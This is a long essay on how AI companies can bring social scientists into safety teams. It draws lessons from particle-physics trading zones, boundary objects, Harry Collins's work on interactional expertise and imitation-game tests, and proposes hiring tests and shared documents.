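Some people who know the field well think it needs only a handful of social scientists. A computational cognitive scientist made this case in an online essay, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, written while Irving was at DeepMind. The author thought the title of the 2019 paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, misled readers, because the jobs it described suited people with a doctorate in cognitive science or neuroscience who could program and had run large experiments, and perhaps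 two such jobs at most opened each year. One applicant for a DeepMind post on human experiments told the author that the early stages tested neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. The author also found the work unappealing, because experiments that imitate an AI system aren't mainly about understanding people.

The estimate of jobs is out of date, now that Anthropic has an economics team and the UK institute runs experiments with tens of thousands of participants. The point about skills has held up better. Hackenburg and Hewitt both designed experiments and trained models. Carro's debate study has 17 authors, most of whom list a computing or AI institute, and only two list a neuroscience laboratory or brain institute. The team still ran five experiments on people, with ethics approval and sample sizes planned in advance. For questions about judgement and persuasion,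 a few quantitative researchers seem to be enough, and a large department would add little.

Technical teams also increasingly study social questions by themselves. For *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) collected 101,919 AI papers posted on a public archive between 2014 and 2024. They classed each author by the fields that author had published in before. They then trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to spot ethical or social concerns in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

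Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, expressed social concerns in 20.9% of their sentences, against 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. Their main research question was also more often a social one (35% against 8%). But from 2014 to 2024, the computer scientists' share of all sentences expressing social concerns rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while the share from those mixed teams fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The computer scientists' share of all papers stayed about the same, so their share of these sentences grew because they changed what they wrote about.

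Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences' requirements for ethics statements may have worked, that the field has turned towards applications, or that some of these computer scientists are really computational social scientists. The method can't tell computational social scientists from computer scientists, because it labels a sociologist who publishes almost entirely in computer science as a computer scientist. The archive also leaves out much of what companies do, and the software failed to extract an abstract from 86% of the papers.

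The figures also don't measure the quality of the research. The classifier counts a sentence about hate-speech detectors being too unreliable for practical use, whether or not the paper defines hate speech sensibly. A team could score highly by mentioning fairness often, even if it measured fairness badly.

A technical team can reasonably work alone when somebody has already worked out how to measure the effect on people. For example, it could reuse Hackenburg's before-and-after opinion ratings on a new model. If the team has to invent the measure, as it might for dependence on a chatbot, it should bring in a social scientist before building the test, because a bad measure spoils every result based on it. The evidence for this rule is thin. It comes mostly from the explainable AI case and interviewees' complaints about weak measures, and none of these studies compared a mixed team with a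 purely technical one on the same question.

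## Setting up exchange between specialists: lessons from particle physics

Particle physicists have put different kinds of specialist on the same project for far longer than AI companies have. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, studied how these specialists worked together when they disagreed about so much. He explained it with the idea of a trading zone, a setting in which groups with different languages and standards exchange work without agreeing on everything.

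*Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes twentieth-century particle physics as three subcultures: theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each had its own journals, conferences and idea of a convincing argument. Experimenters accepted an effect as real on grounds that would not have satisfied a theorist. The groups also changed at different times. Special relativity was a sharp break for theorists in 1905, but experimenters kept working much as before.

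The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists on either side of a revolution, such as Newton's followers and Einstein's, can never fully translate each other's claims. If theorists and experimenters differed as deeply as Galison thought, the same would be true of colleagues in one building, so he had to explain how they worked together.

In 1989 Galison drew on linguists' studies of trading ports to explain how different kinds of specialists can work together. People who need to trade but share no language make up a pidgin, which has few words and regular grammar. If the contact lasts, the pidgin can grow into a creole, a language full enough for children to grow up speaking. The traders have to agree only on the swap, so one may worship a statuette that the other thought merely pretty.

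### What physicists traded

In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The first volume taught experimenters to use Feynman diagrams, drawings of particle collisions that physicists use to calculate how likely each collision is. Bjorken and Drell called this part "a bag of tricks". The second volume, for theorists, explained why the tricks work. Experimenters could calculate without following the proofs, much as theorists could use the measured properties of liquid hydrogen without knowing how anyone measured them. The reduced language was still demanding, since some of the calculations in the experimenters' volume were longer and harder than the theorists' proofs.

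During the Second World War, theoretical physicists worked on radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory with radio engineers, a group of much lower standing. Neither group could have built a working set alone. The engineers often replaced a complicated component with a simple "equivalent circuit", which gave the same output for the same input, and ignored everything else about the component. The physicist Julian Schwinger's job was to produce such circuits for microwave devices. After the war he treated particle collisions in the same way, and this approach became the basis of Nobel-winning work on how light and matter interact.

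The physicists controlled the radar programme, but the engineers changed how the physicists thought. Galison suspects that this fits a pattern some linguists have seen in pidgins, where the weaker group supplies the grammar and the stronger group supplies the words, though he admits the pattern may not be universal. In radar, the engineers contributed ways of calculating and the physicists contributed the terms. If the pattern holds for safety teams, social scientists' influence will show up in how a team runs its tests, such as whether it uses control groups and fixes its sample size in advance, even if everyone uses the engineers' terms.

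Exchange can also start between equals with very little shared understanding. In 1990, a group of string theorists and a group of mathematicians had both counted the same kind of curve on the same geometric shape. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Neither group understood the other's method, but both could see that the results differed. The mathematicians then corrected an error in their computer program and got the physicists' answer. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

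A safety team could start the same way with little effort. Technical researchers could use automated tests to predict how often users will accept a model's wrong answers, and psychologists could measure how often people do. Unlike a shared mission statement, a difference between the two figures would give each side a reason to learn how the other got its number.

Most trading zones don't turn into new disciplines. Biochemistry did, and students can now train in it from the start. "Neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, more or less disappeared. So a manager shouldn't judge a mixed team by whether its members come to think alike.

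### How little people have to agree on

*Trading Plans* (Galison, 2013) describes duck hunters and conservationists near New York City who joined forces to keep developers off a wetland. They disagreed about hunting and what nature is for, but they agreed on keeping the water, plants and ducks in good condition. People from the AI safety and AI ethics communities could cooperate in the same way. A safety researcher who fears a superintelligent machine and an ethics researcher who worries about fraud against pensioners can both use a test of whether a model deceives people.

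Thin agreement can also hide differences in meaning. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) examines how Britain's main funder of applied science brought scientists, social scientists and its own officials together around the phrase "responsible innovation". Murphy and colleagues quote Brigitte Nerlich's observation that a buzzword like this lets people from different backgrounds communicate without being very explicit. "Harm" and "alignment" can work the same way in an AI company. A team may get along for months before somebody has to write a test and its members discover that they meant different things. Murphy and colleagues recommended modest aims for now, mainly better coordination among the people directly involved.

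### Cooperation, coercion and the turtle device

When specialists trade, one side often sets the terms. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and two colleagues distinguished four kinds of trading zone in *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2007). The kinds differ in whether the groups cooperate or one coerces the other, and in whether they end up with one culture or keep separate ones.

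| | The groups merge into one culture | The groups stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| **They cooperate** | Inter-language zone: biologists and chemists create biochemistry | Fractionated zone: amateur collectors supply a zoology museum |
| **One side coerces** | Subversive zone: computer users all end up with Microsoft Windows | Enforced zone: slaves row a Roman galley |

In an enforced trading zone, one group makes another use its language. Galley slaves, for example, learned enough Latin to follow orders, while their masters learned nothing about them. In a subversive trading zone, one way of working gradually replaces the others without anyone ordering it, as when the alternatives to Windows dwindled until most users worked in the same way. An AI company can slide into a subversive zone without noticing. If projects get computing time only when their results fit on a benchmark chart, the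 economists will learn to produce benchmark charts, and after a few years the company may have no economists who think differently from its engineers.

A trading zone can also move from one kind to another, as the history of the turtle excluder device shows. The device is a metal grid inside a shrimp net that lets shrimp through but guides turtles out an opening so they don't drown. According to Jenkins's *Reducing Sea Turtle Bycatch in Trawl Nets*, the American government got involved in the 1970s, after sea turtles came under the Endangered Species Act. Shrimpers in Georgia and South Carolina had already put grids in their nets to keep out jellyfish, and according to Hakai Magazine's *The Tough Sell of Turtle-Saving Tech*, those grids inspired the government's design.

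At this stage the zone was fractionated, because government scientists and shrimpers had different cultures and no law forced the shrimpers to take part. Few shrimpers adopted the device, because they expected to lose shrimp through the opening. In 1987 the government made it compulsory, which turned the zone into an enforced one. In 1989 angry shrimpers blockaded ports on the Gulf of Mexico.

Events were calmer in Georgia. *The Role of Fisher Engagement in the Acceptance of Turtle Excluder Devices* (Tookes, Yandle and Fluech, 2022) traces the shrimpers' part in the design back to 1980, when the federal fisheries service received a proposal for a device called the "jellyball shooter". The University of Georgia's marine extension service and a partner programme acted as go-betweens while shrimpers helped to design, test and revise later versions, including the Georgia Jumper, which became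 popular. The law remained in force, but daily work in Georgia became fairly cooperative again. NOAA Fisheries' *Gearing Up* (2025) describes government scientists and fishermen still improving the designs together.

Tookes and colleagues think the shrimpers' participation was key to their acceptance of the device. This is plausible but hard to prove from one state. Georgia's shrimpers also had a jellyfish problem, which gave them their own reason to want a grid in the net.

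The case still suggests an approach for a company that decides to make social research compulsory before a launch. Managers can require a result, such as evidence about how teenagers use a feature, and let engineers help design how to get it. If managers rely on compulsion alone, they might face the equivalent of a blockade or, more likely, get superficial assessments like those of the iGEM students. In a chapter on the device as a trading zone, Jenkins found that zones changed when someone's goals changed or when the trade stopped meeting them. The change was often abrupt, but it took longer where people had to learn each other's language. Engineers and psychologists will likewise need longer to become fluent in each other's work than managers need to issue a rule.

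### Shared objects at a museum and a marketing firm

Groups that don't speak each other's language can still cooperate through what sociologists call a boundary object, such as a map, form or specification that each group uses in its own way. The idea comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley.

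Annie Alexander, heir to a sugar and shipping fortune, founded the museum in 1908 to keep a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution, so he needed exact records of which animals lived where over many decades. Hardly any of the others involved cared about his theory. Amateur collectors enjoyed the camping and wanted scientists to take them seriously, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige and donations.

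Star and Griesemer identify four kinds of boundary object at the museum:

- A repository is an indexed store, such as the collection itself, from which each group can take what it needs.
- An ideal type is a simplified description that fits no single case exactly, such as the concept of a species.
- Coincident boundaries are a shared outline with different contents. Collectors' maps of California had campsites and trails on them, while the biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones.
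- A standardised form collects the same facts from everyone. Collectors filled one in for every animal.

The form and its instructions mattered most to Grinnell, who told collectors how to record an animal but not why. They could record animals properly without learning any evolutionary biology, and the rules were short enough not to spoil the trip. But the rules didn't work on everyone, and Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls the scientists wanted.

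A safety team should be cautious about copying the museum for two reasons. Star and Griesemer admit that the surviving records contain far more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the collectors and trappers, so the cooperation may look smoother than it was. Grinnell also designed the form, and collectors could either fill it in or stay away. A social scientist who fills in an engineer's template is in the same position as those collectors.

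An AI company works much faster than a museum, so a study of an interactive marketing firm is a closer comparison. In *Life in the Trading Zone*, Katherine Kellogg, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates describe how staff from different professions coordinated under tight deadlines and constant change. They could move quickly and adapt because they kept their unfinished work where others could see it, put it into forms that other professions could read, and kept revising it to fit together.

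It also caused trouble, as the professions kept fighting over who was responsible for what. People put speed ahead of quality, played down their differences, misread each other's work and had to redo it. This was one firm, so we can't tell how common these problems are, but they are what one would expect when people pass slides around and have no time to discuss them. If a psychologist reduces a study to two bullet points for a launch meeting, the engineers may remember the result and forget the conditions under which it held. Anyone who writes a shared document should therefore state where a finding stops applying, and be in the room when the team uses it.

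### Physics with three thousand authors

The largest collaborations in particle physics now work at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva. When the teams for its two biggest general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, each team's paper had nearly 3,000 authors. Trading goes on inside these teams too. Galison notes that physicists who spoke with a detector's engineers left out the theory of undiscovered particles and talked about gas, circuit failure rates and radiation damage.

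The leaders of a particle physics collaboration can't simply give orders, because most of the physicists work for universities and national laboratories and the leaders can't hire or fire them. Representatives of the member institutes elect the top leader, called the spokesperson, and settle general policy. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing experiments at CERN, reported in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) that leaders seldom settled technical questions by command. Groups presented their work to each other repeatedly until most people accepted a choice.

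Philipp Tuertscher, Raghu Garud and Arun Kumaraswamy studied how ATLAS chose its components and published their findings in 2014. Groups with competing designs had to justify them to reviewers and to each other. This was slow, but it taught them enough about other parts of the detector to cope with problems that nobody had foreseen. A safety team that lets an engineer and a sociologist argue over a test design may gain in the same way, even if the argument seems to waste a week.

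Before physicists in the ATLAS collaboration can submit an analysis to a journal, a small editorial board of colleagues who did not work on it examines it. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration, any member can comment, and the analysts have to reply. CMS has a similar procedure. In many searches for new particles, the analysts also hide the crucial part of the data from themselves until they have finalized their method, so that they can't adjust the method to get the result they hope for. Psychologists do something similar when they register their hypotheses and sample sizes before a study.

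ATLAS and CMS both list authors alphabetically and include people who built or ran the detector, whether or not they worked on the analysis being published. New ATLAS members must first earn authorship, partly through technical work for the experiment. The two collaborations' 2015 joint paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, and the list of names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages.

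The long author list rewards people for dull but necessary work, but outsiders can't tell from it who had the idea. Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN about authorship for an article published in 2006, and found that they relied heavily on informal reputation to judge each other. A young physicist therefore depends on what senior colleagues say in letters and conversation, which probably makes it risky to annoy them.

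Social scientists on a safety team would lose more from this system than physicists do. A sociologist who later applies for a university post needs work that a hiring committee can recognise, and the committee will not know anyone at the company. Published statements of who did what, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study, are a better model.

### What a safety team can borrow

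Some of the reasons physicists cooperate so well don't apply in an AI company. Almost everyone in ATLAS has studied physics, so even a theorist and a detector builder took the same early courses, while a sociologist and a machine-learning engineer may have taken none in common.

Physicists in a collaboration also need the same apparatus. No university can build its own Large Hadron Collider, and the people who run the detector and the people who analyse its data depend on each other. At an AI company, the dependence is more one-sided. Social scientists can do little without access to the model, its logs and its users, but engineers can release a model without any social scientists. Exchange worked in radar because each side had something the other needed. If the social scientists on a safety team can't offer the engineers something they lack, such as a reliable measure of whether users are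 becoming dependent on a chatbot, the engineers will probably be polite to them but work as before.

Disciplines also differ in what they count as proof. Particle physicists don't announce a discovery until the odds that chance alone would produce so strong a signal are about one in 3.5 million. Psychologists commonly accept one in twenty, and an ethnographer who has spent three months with 15 users doesn't use odds at all. None of these standards is wrong for its purpose, but an engineer can easily take the difference as a sign that social science is weak. Even sharing a tool may not resolve such differences. *Exploring the Trading Zones of Digital STS* (Jensen, 2020) followed two projects in which scholars who study science and technology took up digital methods and struggled to reconcile the tools with their theoretical commitments.

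These differences make shared documents more important, since the team can't count on a shared background. AI companies already have three kinds of these documents or could easily create them.

| Document | Use to technical researchers | Use to social scientists | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test specification | What to run, on which model, and what counts as a pass | Which people and situations the test stands for | Both, with social scientists deciding how to define the human behaviour it measures |
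| Grading rubric | Scores for testing or training a model | A definition that different raters apply in the same way | Social scientists, after trials with raters, and engineers where a rule can't be automated |
| Statement of wanted behaviour | Source of examples and feedback for training | Assumptions about what is good for users, which they can check | One named owner, who must answer proposals from either group in writing |

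Suppose a company needs a grading rubric to score conversations for signs that a user has become dependent on its chatbot. An engineer might count messages per day, which is easy to automate. A psychologist would point out that a student revising for an exam sends many messages and stops afterward, while a lonely person might send only a few but cancel dinner with a friend to do it. If the psychologist can only comment, the rubric will probably keep counting messages. A psychologist who can edit the rubric's definition of dependence will change every score based on it, and perhaps the model too, if the company trains on those scores.

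The statement of wanted behaviour has the widest reach. When a company trains a model on it, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution, changing one sentence can affect how the model treats millions of people, so it would be unwise to let everyone edit it freely. A reasonable compromise is to name an owner who must give reasons for refusing a change, much as ATLAS analysts must reply to their colleagues' comments.

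The case for letting both groups make changes rests partly on BioBike, an online programming platform for biologists. Shrager's *The evolution of BioBike* (2007) describes how biologists and programmers extended the platform's vocabulary together as they worked. The two groups used the new terms both as working code and as a pidgin for talking to each other. Shrager considered this unusual because collaborators can seldom change the tools through which they work. BioBike is a single case, told by someone close to it, and programming languages are easier to extend than company policies.

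Changes to a rubric have to wait until the study using it ends, because a team that edits it halfway through can't compare the early scores with the later ones. The team can number each version, freeze it while a study runs, and collect proposed changes for the next version.

A manager, or an auditor with access, can also use version histories to check the exchange easily. If engineers made every edit to the rubric and the test specifications over a year, the social scientists are in the same position as Grinnell's collectors, who supplied specimens for a form that someone else designed.

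## Hiring and training people who can speak both languages

A psychologist who is allowed to edit a rubric still has to judge whether an engineer's objection to the edit is sound. When disciplines cooperate but stay separate, somebody has to understand the other discipline's language without being trained in it. Harry Collins, the sociologist who helped classify trading zones, spent decades among physicists and used himself as a test case for this kind of understanding.

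Collins distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialty's work, such as training a model or running a clinical trial. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the specialty's language to discuss and judge that work, without the ability to do it. People who do the work are usually fluent too, so the cases worth studying are people who have only the fluency.

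### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins first interviewed physicists searching for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop they held, and saw more of them than of other sociologists. Collins (2017) recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could keep up when they talked physics over lunch, though he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

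*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument that shows this fluency. In 2000 Collins spoke with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the big detectors needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a method of reusing laser light, which the big detectors would depend on. It hadn't, and Collins then asked whether power recycling might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but he thought removing that noise would be hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

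A safety team would want a social scientist to ask whether a result will hold under different conditions. Suppose an engineer says that a safeguard works on a small model and will also work on the large one. A psychologist who understands the engineering might ask whether the large model will have the same tools and conversations of the same length.

### The seven-question test

Collins and his colleagues test fluency with an imitation game, in which specialists read answers without knowing who wrote them and judge which came from a real specialist. In Collins's first game, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

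That is a strong result for those seven questions. If each judge had had a 30% chance of spotting Collins, all nine would have missed him only about 4% of the time. Collins's co-author, Robert Evans, knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) reports that he also took a test and did not pass.

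Some retellings of Collins's test get it wrong. *Nature* reported it in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", which makes it sound like a hoax, although Collins was showing what he understood. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes one expert questioning a sociologist hidden among several physicists. In the actual test, Collins was up against one physicist, and nine judges read the answers.

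### The eight-question test

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he took a harder test. A Cardiff physicist who had helped him before set eight new questions. The nine people who answered were three gravitational-wave specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department as specialists, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins. Markers read all 72 answers in random order and gave each between 1 point ("does not know" the field) and 4 points ("knows" it), so a person could score from 8 to 32. The table shows average scores, with a column for each group of markers.

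| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two informed social scientists | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their own colleagues and six above the physicists from nearby fields. Those three physicists averaged only two points more than the social scientists, though the best of them had picked up the subject from seminars, peer review and semi-popular articles. Training in a nearby technical field did not replace years of conversation with specialists. So an AI company shouldn't assume that a computer science degree lets a social scientist follow a safety team's arguments, or that an engineer who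 builds its payment system can follow them much better than a well-read economist.

The table also shows that weak markers can't tell experts apart. The two social scientists who didn't know the field gave every group between 17 and 20. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and everybody else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave every group between 17 and 19.

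A personnel manager can't judge whether a sociologist understands machine learning, and engineers can't judge whether the same candidate is any good at sociology. A company hiring its first social scientists should therefore pay outside social scientists to assess the candidates in their own discipline.

With only Collins and three specialists in the sample, nobody can tell whether the two-point gap between him and them means anything.

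### How fluency fades

One of the eight questions asked what noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to escape the effect of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. He gave the physicists low marks for answering differently. After many inquiries, he learned that his knowledge was ten years out of date. Physicists had since found that the wind mattered little and that the serious noise came from tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which a detector can escape only at much greater depth.

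Collins thought he could repair gaps like this with a few emails or a short conversation. He was more worried about no longer knowing the people. In September 2015, when LIGO detected its first gravitational wave, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew roughly 20 of them. He guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He could still read the arguments, but he often couldn't tell how seriously to take them.

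Specialists routinely rely on this knowledge of each other. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Few of his colleagues still believed his earlier claims to have detected such waves, and when Collins asked around the field about the paper, he found that nobody but him had read it. The paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automated screening of a large online archive. Physicists ignored it because they knew what their colleagues thought of Weber.

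Collins said in a Scientific American interview, *Scientists Know Better Than You*, that the only way to keep up with a field is to be immersed in its specialists' talk. AI research changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics did in the 2000s. A social scientist who leaves a technical team for a year to run a survey will probably come back out of date, so it makes sense for them to keep attending the team's weekly meetings even while running the survey.

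### What the imitation game leaves out

The game favoured Collins because its rules banned mathematical questions and the organisers removed obvious signs of each person's style. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a fluent sociologist would. One of the two outside physicists in the 2015 test marked almost at random, which counts a little against that view. But those physicists were marking answers in words, and a referee may have to check a calculation. A company could sensibly let a fluent social scientist question a technical plan, but not be the only person to approve it.

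Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fully learn a practice by talking about it. Hubert Dreyfus held that people become experts by physically doing things. Collins thinks that, in principle, conversation alone can teach a person to understand a practice as well as its practitioners do. Ribeiro and Lima sided largely with Dreyfus and argued that talking, watching and doing lead to different levels of understanding. In their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans accepted that watching may speed up learning but denied that it is necessary.

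Collins and Evans's best evidence was that blind people, who hear sighted people talk all their lives, could pass as sighted. A larger experiment contradicts it. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges assessed the 32 descriptions one at a time. Sighted judges recognised blind pretenders better than chance, at a rate equivalent to an unbiased judge being right about 63% of the time, so the imitations were good but not perfect. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because the judges could not ask follow-up questions and crossing a street depends heavily on sight.

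A safety team doesn't have to settle this question either. The team can let social scientists do some of the work, such as running a standard test on a model or writing examples for training, much as a social scientist in a biology laboratory might learn one of its techniques. This is essential if Dreyfus was right, and it still saves time if Collins is.

Arsal and colleagues also found that years of contact don't guarantee insight. Their judges included 39 sighted professionals with an average of 13 years' experience teaching blind people to get around. They were somewhat better than sighted students at spotting sighted people pretending to be blind, but the difference could have been due to chance. Five years of working with engineers is therefore weak evidence that a job candidate is fluent in their language.

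Plaisance and Kennedy object that the imitation game rewards people for sounding like specialists. Their main example is a group of AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research from researchers and then got them to change drug trials. The activists argued that, for people with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, an experimental drug with bad side effects could do less harm than no drug. Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists would probably have failed the game, because they criticised the medical establishment and many had no academic training. They say it would be better to ask whether an outsider can "interact interestingly" with specialists, a phrase from Collins and Evans's own early work.

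Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, which may set an impossibly high standard. But they worry that a loose definition would let anyone with strong views claim expertise. They point to parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism, and who cared deeply but had no way of knowing which papers vaccine researchers took seriously.

Both sides are partly right. Hiring only people who sound like the engineers defeats the purpose of hiring social scientists, but an organisation that never checks candidates' technical understanding will end up with advisers whom the engineers can safely ignore. Hiring managers can address both problems by marking answers for correctness and separately testing whether the candidate has something new to say.

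### A test for a safety team

The following procedure adapts Collins's eight-question test:

1. Two technical researchers on the team write eight questions about problems that the team has argued over in the past six months. The questions need no code or calculation, but they do need judgement. For example: "A model's safety score rose ten points after retraining. What would you check before believing it?" The writers agree in advance on what a good answer contains.
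2. The candidate answers aloud under supervision, without AI tools. So do three of the team's other technical researchers and a comparison group of three engineers from elsewhere in the company. Somebody transcribes the answers and removes names and verbal habits.
3. Four more technical researchers mark the answers in random order on Collins's scale of 1 to 4. A small team can borrow markers from another organisation. With 56 answers at three minutes each, this takes each marker nearly three hours.
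4. Before anyone looks at the candidate's score, the organiser checks that each marker put the team's researchers clearly above the comparison group. If a marker didn't, somebody else marks the answers.
5. The candidate marks the other people's answers too. Collins thought that recognising a right answer shows nearly as much understanding as giving one, and his own marks separated the specialists from the rest by at least ten points.
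6. The candidate spends an hour with two engineers on a real test plan. Afterwards the engineers write down what, if anything, they would now change.

The supervision in step 2 matters because fluent writing is now weak evidence of understanding. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. It wrote fluent, detailed answers that physicists marked at or near zero. The researchers did not test the answers on the public, but saw no reason why a non-specialist would doubt them. Newer models could also let a candidate who understands nothing submit eight correct answers.

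The comparison group gives the score its meaning, since a generous marker raises everybody's marks. The organiser can work out how far the candidate has got from the comparison group's average to the specialists' average:

(candidate − comparison group) ÷ (specialists − comparison group)

For Collins in 2015, the score is (25 − 19) ÷ (27 − 19), or 0.75. A social scientist who scores about 0.7 or more can probably take part in technical meetings without an interpreter. One who scores between 0.3 and 0.7 needs a training plan and a technical partner. One who scores below 0.3 understands little more than an engineer from another department does. These cut-offs are a judgement, and no experiment supports them. Because there are only eight questions, a company should ignore differences of two or three points.

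Rejecting a good social scientist for a low score would be a mistake. Collins needed years to become fluent, and a strict pass mark, like the DeepMind recruitment rounds that tested coding but not research on people, would mostly select people who had already worked in machine learning. At the hiring stage, the score is better used as a starting point for training. The organisation can repeat the test every year with new questions.

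Between tests, a manager can do two quick checks. One is to give the social scientist ten recent papers and ask which ones the technical researchers take seriously, and why. The other is to list everyone who wrote in the team's main discussion channel last month and ask the social scientist whose judgement they could describe. In 2015, Collins could have done this for 20 of 45 people.

The results warrant caution because neither Collins nor Arsal and colleagues checked whether people who do well in such games go on to improve a mixed team's work.

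### Teaching engineers about studies of people

Social scientists on a safety team can pick up engineers' language because they hear it all day. Engineers seldom hear social scientists discuss their methods, so they won't pick up that language the same way. This may be one reason technical researchers find qualitative methods unfamiliar.

Engineers don't need to become psychologists, but interactional expertise is a reasonable goal for them. *Expertise Across Disciplines*, an article on disaster research teams, describes this as knowing enough to talk productively with experts and read their research with a solid understanding. An engineer with that much knowledge could look at the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues and ask why one group started ten points behind the other.

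Engineers can learn much of this by helping with a study. Suppose an engineer writes the survey question "How helpful was the safety warning?" and then watches five people answer it in a pilot. Three rate the warning as helpful, but two of those three turn out never to have noticed it. The engineer will remember this longer than a lecture on leading questions. Sitting in on interviews and drafting one ethics application would teach engineers why studies of people take months.

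The eight-question test also works for technical staff, with social scientists writing and marking the questions. Testing only the social scientists would suggest to everyone that the company values technical knowledge more.

Horn and Urias (2023) studied a student team whose members avoided their differences and hid what they didn't know, and they recommend training people to switch between the roles of expert and non-expert. One student team is weak evidence, but people whose pay depends on looking competent have even more reason to hide their ignorance. A senior engineer who asks a basic question about sampling in front of the team probably helps more than a training day. For companies that do want a training day, *Challenges facing interdisciplinary researchers* describes a workshop in which small groups worked on a joint research question, listed the obstacles they had met, and then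 heard from four people with long experience of such projects.

### Running a mixed panel

Some organizations pay people to work between disciplines. In France, the health research institute INSERM and the agricultural research institute INRA have answered government questions on subjects such as workplace stress and animal pain by assembling panels of scientists from several fields. The managers who run these panels usually have a scientific degree in a broadly related area but are not specialists in the subject.

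Managers of panels that bring together scientists from different fields have developed techniques that a safety team could copy. Each scientist presents their own field's research to the whole panel, and people from other fields question it. The managers give everyone the same template for assessing studies, and ask anyone who leaves out a study to explain why. They write the joint summary themselves, partly because scientists find it easier to criticise a manager's draft than a colleague's. One reader from a nearby field and one from a distant field then check each chapter. If the panel still can't agree, the report gives both views.

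Choosing the members comes first, though. The animal pain panel began with mostly livestock scientists and considered publications from the cognitive sciences too late to debate the conclusions properly. A company studying whether its chatbot harms teenagers could make the same mistake by not looking at developmental psychology until just before the last meeting.

The managers learned these techniques by trial and error, and most of the evidence that the techniques work comes from the managers themselves. Panel members may judge the results differently. *There Is No One Truth* reports that members of Germany's COVID-19 advisory committees disagreed about whether the exchange between disciplines had succeeded, and that some said a few people had dominated the discussion.

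### Understanding without influence

Collins found a weak point in Barish's argument, but he didn't think this gave him a say in how to build LIGO. Barish would act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it, while Collins said of himself that "nothing turns on what I think". In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue more generally that people who are fluent in a field but can't do its work should usually not hold the power that goes with a specialist's responsibility.

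Collins did imagine an exception, in which gravitational waves and power lines together caused cancer. Physicists tend to play down their remaining doubts once they have settled a question, but if public health were at stake, a fluent outsider could press them to state those doubts openly. Safety decisions at an AI company are more like this imaginary case than like LIGO, because millions of people use the product. A social scientist who asks how sure the engineers are is therefore useful, even if the engineers know far more about the model.

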